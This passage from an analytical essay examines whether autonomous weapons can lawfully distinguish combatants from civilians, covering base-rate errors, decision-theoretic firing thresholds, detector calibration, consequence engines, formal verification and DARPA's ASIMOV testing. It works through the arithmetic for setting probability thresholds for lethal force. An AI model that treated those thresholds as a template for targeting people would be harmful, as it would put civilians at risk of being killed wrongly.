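The campaign group Article 36 explains in *Targeting people* (2019) that an autonomous weapon would recognise human beings by contours, features or gestures, which it calls "proxy indicators". The legal categories depend instead on a person's role or conduct. An attacker may target a state's soldiers and those members of an organised armed group whose continuing function is to fight. A civilian loses protection by taking a direct part in hostilities, which *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines as a person's specific involvement in hostile acts, as distinct from the general conduct of war.

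| Sensor reading | Legal question | Why the reading doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A uniform | Is he a combatant who can still fight? | Army medics wear uniforms and are protected, and so are the badly wounded |
| A rifle | Does he fight for an armed group, or is he taking a direct part now? | A shopkeeper may carry one to guard his stock |
| Raised arms | Does he mean to surrender? | He may be signalling to his comrades, and a man with injured arms can't raise them |
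| A man running at a checkpoint | Is he attacking it? | He may be running away from something behind him |

### Sharkey's objection

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, used this gap to argue for a ban. His paper *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (Sharkey, 2012) gives the Israeli Harpy as an example. This weapon circles until it detects a radar signal, looks the signal up in a database, and dives on the radar if the signal isn't friendly. It can't tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school.

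Sharkey thought the sensors of the time were inadequate. They might establish that something was a human being but not much more, and British teenagers defeated surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets. He also argued that a programmer must specify every element of a procedure, and that the law contains no definition of a civilian that anyone could turn into code. The 1977 protocol defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. The definition in the ICRC's *Civilian person* likewise depends on membership of an armed force or group, which isn't visible.

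Even with good sensors, Sharkey continued, a robot would lack the common sense and battlefield awareness that people use to interpret what they see. He suspected that human-level discrimination might be beyond any feasible computation, though he conceded that he could be surprised. Similarly, Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty seconds to comply*, expected robots to struggle to recognise surrender, because the signals soldiers use to show it depend on context.

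Sharkey's point about sensors is now dated. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), a *New York Times* investigation found that operators had directed the drone to the station and that software on board then chose the target. People who examined the wreckage thought the drone had used visual recognition to pick out propane tanks. If they are right, a computer cheap enough to throw away can now find a propane tank, but finding one doesn't establish whether it supplies an army or motorists.

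The point about definitions also applies less to learned classifiers, which engineers train on labelled images without writing a definition. Somebody still has to know the right labels, which can be hard in war. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an American attack on a vehicle in the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019. Software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing images and video with AI, detected the vehicle after human observers had missed it, and the ground commander called in the attack, which killed two men. The survivor, who lost an arm, told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he told the truth, training data based on the official finding would wrongly label his vehicle as a correct detection, and the next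 system would learn from that error.

### The replies to Sharkey

Soldiers can't see legal status either. They infer it from clothes, conduct and place, and often get it wrong. Just Security cites an investigation by the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal of more than 100 coalition air strikes in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017. One in five strikes killed civilians, over 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Many of the deaths seemed to result from flawed or outdated intelligence that confused civilians with combatants. Others happened because civilians were close to a real target. The one-in-five figure therefore includes more than mistaken identity, but it still shows that the human standard is far from perfect.

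If that is the standard, a robot needs only to infer status as reliably as the soldiers it replaces, and Arkin's point that it can risk waiting for a clearer view counts in its favour. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, which restates Sharkey's case, proposes studying the causes of human error and training soldiers better instead.

Another reply is to give the machine an easier job. Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, said that machine learning can be very unreliable but that autonomous weapons can be highly reliable "in a narrow range of lawful behaviours". Her example was the close-in gun that defends a ship. This seems right for such guns, because few civilian objects fly at a warship like a missile, so a sensor reading nearly settles whether the target may lawfully be attacked. It rarely does so when the target is a person. The Red Cross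 makes a similar division in its policy. In November 2026, as Anews reported, it urged states to ban autonomous weapons that directly target humans or behave unpredictably, and to restrict the others.

### How a 95% accurate detector can be wrong half the time

Suppose engineers do build a good detector of combatants. It flags 95% of the combatants it sees and correctly passes over 95% of the civilians. Whether a flagged person is likely to be a combatant still depends on how many combatants there are in the crowd. In a crowd of 2,000:

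| Combatants in the crowd | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flagged people who are combatants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (50%) | 950 | 50 | 95% |
| 100 (5%) | 95 | 95 | 50% |
| 20 (1%) | 19 | 99 | 16% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. In the lower two there are so many civilians that a 5% error rate among them produces as many alarms as the combatants do, or more. In general, if *b* is the share of combatants (the base rate), *h* the share of combatants whom the detector flags and *f* the share of civilians whom it flags, the probability that a flagged person is a combatant is

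*bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

A second look helps if its errors are independent of the first look's. Each alarm from this detector would then multiply the odds that a person is a combatant by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Where 5% of the crowd are combatants, the odds start at 1 to 19 and rise to even after one alarm, 19 to 1 after two (95%) and 361 to 1 after three (99.7%). But a shovel that looks like a rifle from the front will still look like one in the next hundred frames from that angle. To get roughly independent evidence, the robot has to move or use a different kind of sensor, and it has eight seconds to do so at the gate.

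### Deriving the threshold

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) quotes the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, under which objects "are either military objectives or they are not". A robot can only estimate the probability that an object is a military objective, so someone must decide how high that probability has to be before the robot may attack. Decision theory offers a way to set this threshold.

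Let *p* be the probability that the target is legitimate, C<sub>w</sub> the cost of a wrongful attack and C<sub>m</sub> the cost of missing a legitimate target. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the robot attacks, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)C<sub>w</sub>. If it holds its fire, the expected cost is *p*C<sub>m</sub>. Attacking has the lower expected cost when

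(1 − *p*)C<sub>w</sub> < *p*C<sub>m</sub>, which rearranges to *p* > C<sub>w</sub> / (C<sub>w</sub> + C<sub>m</sub>).

The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If a wrongful attack is 99 times as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 99/100, or 0.99. If it is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 0.9, and if the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 0.5.

A threshold of 0.99 is very demanding when most people in a crowd are civilians. If 5% of the crowd are combatants and a detector identifies 95% of them, a single alarm can justify an attack only if the detector wrongly flags no more than about one civilian in 2,000. If 1% are combatants, the limit falls to about one civilian in 10,000, and confirming an error rate that low takes a very large test.

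Under this formula, a robot could also shoot someone who is probably harmless, which many people will find alarming. Suppose that a grenade at the gate would kill ten people in the queue, and that the programmer counts every death equally. C<sub>w</sub> is then 1, C<sub>m</sub> is 10, and the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 0.09. The robot would shoot a man who was about 90% likely to be harmless. It would not consider the gate, because the formula compares only shooting with doing nothing. A programmer could add warnings, barriers and a further second of watching as options with harms of their own, but if none of them was available, the threshold would still be 0.09.

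### The presumption of civilian status

The First Additional Protocol requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether he is one. Lawyers don't read this rule literally. A literal reading would require certainty (a threshold of 1) and forbid nearly every attack, since some doubt almost always remains. Mina Radončić and Ash Stanley-Ryan report in the Lieber Institute's *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (2025) that there is general agreement that an attacker doesn't need "absolute conviction", but very little agreement beyond that.

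They found that one state applies the rule only if "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment of the available facts. Another state's manual protects people until its forces are sure they are not civilians. A third weighs the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking, which is the threshold formula in words. The three armies could therefore program different values of τ, each consistent with its government's reading of the same rule.

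Since July 2023, US commanders have had to presume that people are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives, according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*. The earlier Department of Defense manual denied that customary law contained any such presumption and warned that one could encourage fighters to hide among civilians. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) defended the old position, which held that a presumption might require more certainty than war allows.

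For an engineer, a presumption of civilian status means that a robot with no information about a person should label them a civilian. It doesn't set how much information is needed to overturn that label, which the American wording leaves to the commander's good faith.

The man at the gate is probably a civilian, and the doubt is mostly about whether he is attacking. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its experts disagreed about whether the presumption covers doubt about conduct. The lawyer Michael Schmitt has argued that an attacker should instead be able to presume direct participation when a civilian's own choices created the doubt. Nils Melzer, who supports the Red Cross's more protective view, replies that the doubt often comes from where people are, for instance because they are approaching a checkpoint. Melzer's point is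 stronger for robots that guard gates, since everyone they observe is approaching a gate.

### A minimum that costs can't lower

The threshold of 0.09 is an example of what the legal philosopher Adil Haque calls the Balancing Approach, in which the required certainty depends on what is at stake. Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, objects that this approach would let soldiers intentionally kill people who are almost certainly civilians. He proposes that, whatever the benefit, a soldier may not intentionally kill someone he believes to be a civilian or does not reasonably believe to be a combatant.

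Above that minimum, Haque makes the required certainty depend on how bad each possible mistake would be, but he treats killing a person as worse than letting one die. For targeted killings of people who pose no immediate threat, he requires conclusive reason to believe that they are combatants, with rare exceptions. He also requires soldiers to accept as much risk as it takes to reach the necessary certainty, and to hold their fire if they can't or won't.

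*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), a reply to Haque, sets the minimum at a preponderance of the evidence, so the target must be more likely than not a combatant. One reason it gives is that a standard based on belief raises conceptual and practical problems. An evidence standard also helps engineers, who would not have to settle whether a robot believes anything. But it puts the minimum at just over 0.5. In the crowd with 5% combatants, each person the detector flags has a probability of exactly 0.5 of being a combatant, so the slightest further evidence that he is one would put him over the minimum.

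In *In dubious battle*, Lazar considers a fixed threshold modelled on the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, and argues that it faces insurmountable difficulties. He examines the alternative of building moral duties into decision theory. One problem with any fixed threshold is that permitted risks accumulate. If a robot makes 100 attacks, each with an independent 0.99 probability of a legitimate target, every attack may meet the threshold, but the chance that at least one is wrongful is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%.

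In separate work on risky killing, Lazar argues that how seriously a killing wrongs the victim depends partly on how likely it was that he was not liable to be killed. If so, C<sub>w</sub> varies, because killing an innocent person is worse when the evidence that he was liable is weak than when it is strong. A programmer who took C<sub>w</sub> from a case of honest and nearly unavoidable error would then set the threshold too low for doubtful cases.

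### When the certainty value is wrong

All of this assumes that λ is a real probability. A detector is *calibrated* if, for example, 99% of the people it scores at 0.99 are combatants. Suppose that only 90% are. If attacking a non-combatant has a cost of 99 and sparing a combatant has a cost of 1, the expected cost of attacking such a person is 0.1 × 99, or 9.9, against 0.9 for holding fire. The robot would still attack, because the score had reached the threshold, even though the expected cost of attacking is eleven times that of holding fire.

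A detector can be calibrated in one place and badly wrong in another without any change to its software. If half the people in its training images were combatants, it would correctly give a flagged person in those images a 0.95 probability of being one. In a crowd with 5% combatants, the same picture should score 0.5, but the detector would still give it 0.95. A threshold of 0.9, set before the mission, would then allow attacks that had an even chance of being wrongful. The proportion of combatants also changes during a mission, for example when the fighters leave a village and the market opens. Someone would have to keep updating the robot's estimate of that proportion, and armies often don't know how many fighters are present.

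The appearance of people and places changes too. Shabibi reports that engineers first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. A model trained on one country's vehicles, clothes and light may do worse in another country. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* adds that faulty sensors and mislabelled data can make targeting systems less accurate. If a model computes a score of 0.99 from an image taken through a dirty lens, the system will display that score unless engineers have added a way to detect images unlike those in training.

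Enemies also try to make the detector fail. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019) observes that methods of defeating new sensors, some of them quite simple, develop in step with the sensors, and that weaker armed groups have learned the value of not distinguishing themselves from civilians. A fighter who keeps his rifle under a blanket until the last moment hides the feature the detector relies on most. If commanders respond by lowering the threshold, civilians who were hiding nothing are more likely to be attacked. The law forbids fighters to pretend to be civilians or to surrender in order to kill, but a robot can't count on them to obey it. Enemies who learn which features the detector uses can change them, so deception, unlike bad weather, can get worse in response to improvements in the detector.

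### What the evidence from the field can support

An outsider applying the base-rate calculation to a fielded weapon would need to know how often it flags combatants, how often it flags civilians, and how many of each it observes. Public accounts from 2025 and 2026 give none of these figures for Maven. Shabibi writes that the number of American strikes that used its algorithms remains classified. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes that when journalists and campaigners pressed the US government about reported AI-assisted strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had played a part.

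Shabibi could examine civilian harm in Somalia, where American forces began using Maven in December 2017. A companion article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), reports that civilian deaths increased, with no evidence that the software reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This counts against claims that AI had already made the strikes more precise, but it doesn't establish that the software caused the increase. Other changes in the campaign could have done so, and people still decided whom to attack.

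Hehir states flatly that autonomous weapons cannot distinguish a combatant from a child. That claim should be backed by measured error rates, as should a manufacturer's claim of precision. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* offers a way to measure how often large language models choose civilian or dual-use targets in military decisions. It doesn't test whether a model identifies objects correctly, so a model could pass and still mistake a telephone for a grenade.

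## Checking a robot's choices by simulation, proof and testing

A robot can label everyone in front of it correctly and still choose the wrong action. Engineers can check for bad choices while the robot is running by having it simulate its options before it acts. They can also prove beforehand that its software obeys a rule, or test the finished machine.

### Simulating each option first

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, built a robot that simulates its possible next actions before taking one. He calls the mechanism a consequence engine. It starts from a list of possible actions and predicts the result of each, whereas Arkin's governor acts only after other software proposes an attack.

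Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, explain the idea with a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot repeats these steps as it moves:

1. A tracker reports the position and heading of the robot and the person.
2. The engine simulates each possible action, along with what the person will do in the meantime.
3. An evaluator scores the danger in each predicted outcome, separately for the robot and the person, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
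4. A rule picks the action. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot looks after itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide before the person reaches the hole |
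| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

A robot designed to protect only itself would turn left or stand still. A robot following the rule goes right and bumps into the person, because a minor collision is the only outcome that keeps the person out of the hole. It does a small harm to prevent a larger one, as many justified uses of force do.

But the rule does not depend on who is threatening whom. At the depot gate, an engine that only added up danger would shoot the running man if that saved two people in the queue, whether he was attacking them or had set off a panic. An engineer who wanted to use simulation for decisions about force would have to add the legal categories, and the robot would need some way to recognise them.

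The engineer would also have to decide how to combine several scores into one. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) uses the hypothetical example of an autonomous weapon that trades off protecting its own side against proportionality, and suggests that such a system could derive the weight of each automatically. In Arkin's governor, people set the equivalent numbers before the mission. If the system derived them instead, people would no longer make that judgement, and it is not obvious who would be responsible for it.

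### The robots at the hole

Winfield's group tested the engine with small wheeled robots called e-pucks. The "hole" was a 60-centimetre square in an arena 2.2 metres by 1.8. Robot A had the consequence engine. Robot H stood in for a human and could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole.

On its own, robot A steered round the hole every time. When H headed for the hole, A left its route, drove into H's path and triggered H's obstacle avoidance, which turned H away. A succeeded in every run, though the paper does not give the number of runs.

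The researchers then added a second stand-in, H2, so that two "people" headed for the hole at once from the same distance. They ran this 33 times:

| Robots rescued | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 9% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

In the 14 complete failures, there was time to save one of the two robots in danger. Winfield (2014) reports in *On internal models part 2 ethical robot* that robot A started towards one, almost immediately detected the danger to the other, and kept changing course until it was too late to save either. The engine began afresh every half second and kept no record of its last decision, so a tiny change in the robots' positions could reverse its choice. Most of the successes were luck, because the robots' starting positions and times always varied slightly, and sometimes the engine detected one danger early enough to commit A to a rescue.

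Winfield's group deliberately gave A no rule for choosing between H and H2, because it thought ethicists, not engineers, should write one. That is reasonable for the question of whom to save. But under almost any ethical theory, saving one is better than saving neither, and even a crude rule such as "finish the rescue you have started" would have prevented much of the dithering without settling anything controversial.

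A later version does discourage switching. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) let the ethical software impose an action only if its score, on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, beat the next best by at least 0.2. Taken literally, this rule could cause a new failure, because the software would impose neither of two equally good rescues. Their experiments had only one stand-in for a human, so they could not show whether this happens.

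Those experiments used two humanoid robots and tested Asimov's three laws in order of priority. The robot avoided a dangerous spot when left to itself, went there when ordered to, and blocked the stand-in from walking there. In the last experiment, it delayed obeying an order until it had blocked the stand-in. The robot counted the stand-in as safe if the stand-in ended the simulation more than about 36 centimetres from the danger, a distance that follows from two settings the researchers chose arbitrarily.

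### What fits into half a second

The e-puck's engine ran every 0.5 seconds and looked 10 seconds ahead. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so the number of actions it could compare in each cycle was

0.5 × 600 / 10 = 30.

Even this was too much for the robot's own computer, so the simulator ran on a laptop linked to the robot by Wi-Fi, and an overhead camera system did the tracking. The humanoid version ran about once a second and considered at most five options. The robots walked at 3 and 8 centimetres a second.

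The man at the gate covers 2.5 metres in each half-second cycle and arrives after sixteen cycles, or eight seconds, so a ten-second look-ahead is long enough for him. But the engine would also have to simulate the sixty people in the queue. If they slowed the simulator to a tenth of its speed, it could compare only three actions per cycle, perhaps firing, closing the gate and doing nothing. A faster computer would give it time to simulate a warning as well.

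The model of human behaviour would still need fixing. Robot A assumed that H would keep moving in a straight line at the same speed, which worked because H's programmers had made it do nearly that. Whether a shout would stop the running man depends on his intentions, hearing and language. Even a simulator that predicts a bullet's path very well could be almost useless for establishing whether the robot needs to fire.

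### Changing one line

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how little separates a helpful consequence engine from a harmful one. A robot standing in for a human player walked towards one of two buttons, only one of which earned a reward. A second robot knew which one. It could do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either. It predicted how each action would turn out for the player and for itself, then took the action with the highest value. A single line of code defined that value:

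| Setting | Value the robot maximises | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The player's outcome | Waved the player away from the wrong button |
| Competitive | Its own outcome | Went to the right button itself and ignored the player |
| Aggressive | The player's outcome with a minus sign | Pointed to the wrong button when the player was heading for the right one |

There were only three runs for each starting choice, but the conclusion hardly depends on the number of runs. A robot needs to predict what will hurt people in order to protect them, and a programmer who wants to hurt people can use the same predictions. The researchers considered making robots check their rules against a secure server, but thought a determined designer or hacker would get round it, and concluded that the solution has to come from legislation.

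Someone who wants a robot to shoot people can build one without a consequence engine, so for armed robots, accidents seem a more important danger than misuse. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* points out that a typing error could reverse the robot's priorities and still be valid code. The same error in the damage estimator of Arkin's governor would make it choose the weapon release position with the highest expected harm instead of the lowest, although the limit on total harm would still block the worst attacks.

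### Duties written in logic

In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield remarks that a machine can estimate consequences, and that it is much harder to see how to build a robot whose ethics consists of duties. Logicians do have a notation for duties. Deontic logic adds to ordinary logic an operator O, for "it is obligatory that". The other moral terms follow from it:

- an action *a* is forbidden if O(not *a*);
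- *a* is permitted if it is not the case that O(not *a*).

The standard version has two further principles. First, if doing *a* necessarily involves doing *b*, then anyone obliged to do *a* is also obliged to do *b*. Second, nobody is obliged both to do something and not to do it.

In 2006 Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello proposed building robots on such a logic. A robot would take an action only if it could prove from its ethical code that the action was permitted. It would do whatever it could prove was obligatory, and be able to explain its proofs in ordinary English. Their worked example was a hospital where the code had to stop robots from switching off one patient's life support or withholding another's expensive painkiller.

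The trouble starts when rules conflict. Suppose that the gate robot has two orders, to stop anyone who attacks the queue and never to fire towards the queue. An attacker is standing right in front of the queue, and only a shot would stop him:

1. O(stop him), from the first order.
2. O(not fire), from the second.
3. O(fire), because stopping him necessarily involves firing.

Lines 2 and 3 contradict the principle that obligations never conflict. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the robot could prove that it may shoot anyone. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* reports that Bringsjord's group ran into this kind of problem, because even simple contradictions between rules and situations made it hard to guarantee the robot's behaviour. Their system was also slow, which faster computers can remedy. Some logics prevent a contradiction from implying every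 other statement, but the simplest solution is to have someone rank the rules so that one overrides another when they conflict.

### Checking every possible run

Bringsjord's robot would construct proofs while it worked, whereas Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues prove things about a system beforehand. They use model checking, a kind of formal verification, which *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes as assessing whether a formal description of a system satisfies a specification written in logic. A program searches all the system's possible executions for one that breaks the specification. If there is none, the system is proved to satisfy the specification.

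The group checks "belief-desire-intention" agents, which are programs that store beliefs (information treated as true), desires (goals) and intentions (actions the program is committed to) as entries in memory. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) notes that the group's checker, Agent Java PathFinder, examines the same code that the robot will later run. The check takes place before the mission, so it doesn't slow the robot down.

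Suppose the gate robot fires if it believes the man is armed, believes he is attacking and does not believe he has surrendered. The engineer wants to prove that the robot never fires while it believes the man has surrendered. Each of the three beliefs can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. The rule allows a shot in only one of them, and in that one the robot does not believe the man has surrendered.

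The checker also goes through the possible orders of events, which can expose a fault in this apparent proof. The program might test the three beliefs, then receive a report that the man has raised his hands, and then fire. The checker would produce this sequence as a counterexample, and the engineer would have to rewrite the program so that no report can arrive between the test and the shot. Ordinary testing could easily miss the fault, because it appears only if the report arrives within that tiny interval.

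The group's ethical agent, ETHAN, chose between emergency plans for an unmanned aircraft. A separate planner proposed the plans and labelled each with the principles it would violate, such as "do not collide with people" or "do not collide with aircraft". A policy ranked the violations. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* reports that model checking established that the agent selected a plan that violated a principle only if all the other available plans were worse. For example, if every plan breaks the rules of the air except one that would hit people on the ground, and the policy ranks hitting people as worse, the proof guarantees that the aircraft will break the rules.

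ETHAN is useful for armed robots because its planner could use machine learning, which is hard to verify, while the small program that made the final choice stayed simple enough to check. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends the same division in general, with symbolic components making the executive decisions. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield also verified the e-puck's consequence engine, but first they had to replace its numerical scores with logical comparisons of how severe an outcome was and whether a human or a robot suffered it.

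### What a proof leaves out

The proofs cover what the agent does given its beliefs, not whether those beliefs are true. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* gives the example of proving that a robot will eventually believe it has reached its destination. A robot with a faulty positioning system could satisfy that property in the wrong place. A proof about the gate robot's rules would not protect a labourer whose telephone the robot had classified as a grenade. In ETHAN's case, if the planner fails to label a plan as one that would hit people, the agent may choose that plan even though the proof is still valid.

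*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* objects that this kind of verification assumes a single context that the designers foresaw, and only one plan that could apply. The objection about plans seems mistaken, since ETHAN was designed to choose between them. The objection about context is right. The proofs don't cover principles that the policy doesn't mention, and a proof that the robot follows its policy is no evidence that the policy is good.

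Even so, a proof removes one source of wrongful killing. If a robot shot someone who had surrendered, and investigators had a sound proof that it never fires on anyone it believes has surrendered, they could rule out the decision program and look for the fault in the sensors, the labels or the orders.

### A question that no program can always answer

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) argue that there are moral choices a computer provably can't always get right, even with complete information. Their argument rests on Alan Turing's halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever.

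Suppose a program T could always answer this question. A programmer could then write another program, D, which takes any program and uses T to check whether that program stops when run on its own text. If T answers yes, D goes into an endless loop. If T answers no, D stops. If D stops when run on its own text, then T answered yes, so D loops. If D loops, then T answered no, so D stops. Both are impossible, so T can't exist.

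Englert and colleagues turn this into a moral problem. An engineer suspected of sabotage delivers new software for a railway switch. A robot must keep her in custody if the software could ever send a train onto a track where people are working, and release her otherwise. The robot has the complete source code and nothing happens by chance, so there is always a right answer. But no program can always find it, because such a program could also be used to solve the halting problem. This holds even if the switch software finishes quickly on every input, because the robot has to know what the software would do on infinitely many inputs. In their military version, drones inspect the autopilots of vehicle convoys and must use deadly force if, and only if, the software is malicious.

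The theorem is correct but matters little for the decision at the gate. Undecidability requires an unlimited range of cases, and the robot there compares only a handful of actions over a few seconds, using a simulation that ends after ten simulated seconds. Running time is a more immediate problem for a robot with eight seconds to decide. If the switch software accepted inputs of at most 100 bits, a computer could in principle try them all, but at a billion a second it would need about 80 trillion years.

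The theorem also rules out only a method that works for every program. Engineers can still write a particular program so that they can prove what it does, as Dennis and Fisher did. Englert and colleagues themselves recommend that manufacturers supply a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check. An inspector who rejected everything without such a proof would turn away some harmless software but would not pass software that violated the specification. A robot that held fire unless it could establish that force was justified would also err towards caution, though in the convoy example it would let some malicious vehicles drive on.

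Englert and colleagues concede that the undecidable cases may be rare and artificial. They support a ban on autonomous weapons and worry that a government might cite the theorem to excuse a war crime as mathematically unavoidable, which would be a bad excuse for a shooting at a checkpoint.

### DARPA's scale of ethical difficulty

Testing covers what the proofs leave out, because it can exercise the sensors, the labels and the decision together. The largest public effort to design such tests for weapons is DARPA's ASIMOV programme. (The ASIMOV benchmark in Google DeepMind's *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) is unrelated.)

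DARPA's call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), asks for ways to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready a given system is to act in it. It is modeled on the "technology readiness levels" that engineers use to grade how mature an invention is. The contractors must break down the Pentagon's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) into things a tester can observe, such as whether the system considered an alternative or can disengage. They then build simulated scenarios of increasing difficulty, in which enemies use deception or orders change during the mission.

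The programme has two phases of twelve months each, with numerical targets:

| Measure | Meaning | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of scenarios that the benchmark can score correctly | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | Share of trials in which it returns the correct level despite slight changes to the scenario | 68% | 95% |

These pass marks apply to the benchmark, not to the weapons it tests, so a benchmark could meet all of them even if every weapon scored very badly.

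In December 2024 the seven contracts went to CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, SAAB, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. Programme manager T. J. Klausutis told DARPA's news service, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (ASU News) reported that the philosopher Deane-Peter Baker leads the New South Wales project, which includes Arizona State University.

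Since then, mostly measuring tools have appeared. CoVar has announced GEARS, software for designing scenarios and evaluating the conflicts in them. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. It appears to be part of the programme, since its team includes Kitware and Duality Robotics, and Duality AI (2025) announced that it was working with Kitware on ASIMOV.

REBAR breaks the five principles into 135 observable items. For each item, a table converts the conditions of a simulated run into an ethical difficulty between 0 and 100, and the robot either passes or fails. In the example for recognising vehicles from the air, the conditions are the time of day, rain, fog and altitude. The run is scored by its *easiest* condition, so a flight through thick fog at noon counts as easy because the light is good. This keeps a robot from earning too much credit for a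 pass. But the table in this example measures how hard it is to see a vehicle. Choosing between two lives on a clear day would be far harder ethically, and none of the four conditions would reflect that.

Another oddity of the scoring is that a robot can score higher by failing an item. A group's score is the lowest difficulty among the items that the robot passed, so failed items are ignored. In the worked example, a robot faces items of difficulty 30, 50 and 80. It scores 30 if it passes all three and 50 if it fails only the easiest. A separate confidence figure falls from 100% to 67% to reflect the failure, but a buyer who looked only at the score would prefer the worse performance.

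Diller and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated drone that searched for objects such as a mobile radar and reported their locations, but didn't decide whether to attack. The call for proposals also states that ASIMOV aims to measure how weapons reason about ethically complex engagements, rather than how well they detect and classify objects. That is a sensible way to find faults in reasoning, but many wrongful attacks would start with a mistake in classification, so a readiness score that left out those mistakes would be too high.

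### Soldiers as the pass mark

Someone must decide what score a robot needs to pass. One answer, based on Arkin's argument, is that a robot passes if it breaks the laws of war less often than the soldiers it would replace. To apply this standard, testers would have to put soldiers and robots through the same scenarios and count the violations by each.

Comparing robots with soldiers in a simulator would make the soldiers look better than they are in war, though, because nobody in a simulator is afraid of dying or has just lost a friend. Arkin expects robots to do better largely because fear and anger make soldiers do worse. Records from real wars include the effects of fear and anger, but they come from situations different from the simulated ones, and armies often don't know whom they have killed.

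Robots and soldiers with equal error rates can still make different kinds of error. A thousand soldiers would judge a man carrying a shovel somewhat differently from one another, but a thousand robots with the same software may all judge him the same way, so a fault that causes one death in a test could cause many on the first morning of a campaign. The law also requires every feasible precaution, which may be more than the average soldier takes. If a robot can wait for a clearer view because its own survival doesn't matter, it should be held to a higher standard than a frightened soldier.

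### Three thousand trials without a mistake

Suppose that the authorities settle on a fixed limit instead, and require that the robot use force wrongly in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To claim with 95% confidence that *p* is below 0.001, testers need so many clean trials that a robot with an error rate of 0.001 would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

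0.999<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

The robot must therefore complete 2,995 trials without a mistake. If the testers decide in advance to allow one error, they need about 4,740 trials. A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 trials without a mistake. At ten live trials a day, even the first test would take about 300 days.

Comparing the robot with soldiers takes far more trials. If soldiers used force wrongly in 2 encounters out of 1,000 and the robot in 1, testers would need roughly 23,500 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

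A simulator can easily run that many trials, and REBAR can expand a single experiment into tens of thousands of variations. But the calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the encounters the robot will meet. Running one checkpoint scenario three thousand times with different rain and fog shows a good deal about how the robot handles weather, but almost nothing about what it will do when a funeral procession comes down the road. Testers would have to draw their scenarios from the whole range of situations in the coming war, which nobody knows in advance and which the enemy will try to change. They must also restart the count of trials after each software update, unless the engineers can prove that the update leaves the robot's decisions unchanged.

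## Learning moral judgement from examples

Written rules, simulations and proofs all need someone to state the standard first, but people often find it easier to say whether a particular shooting was justified than to explain why. Bottom-up design instead has a program find a pattern in people's verdicts on past cases and apply it to cases that nobody has judged. Learned moral judgement is a system's ability, acquired in this way, to classify actions as right or wrong.

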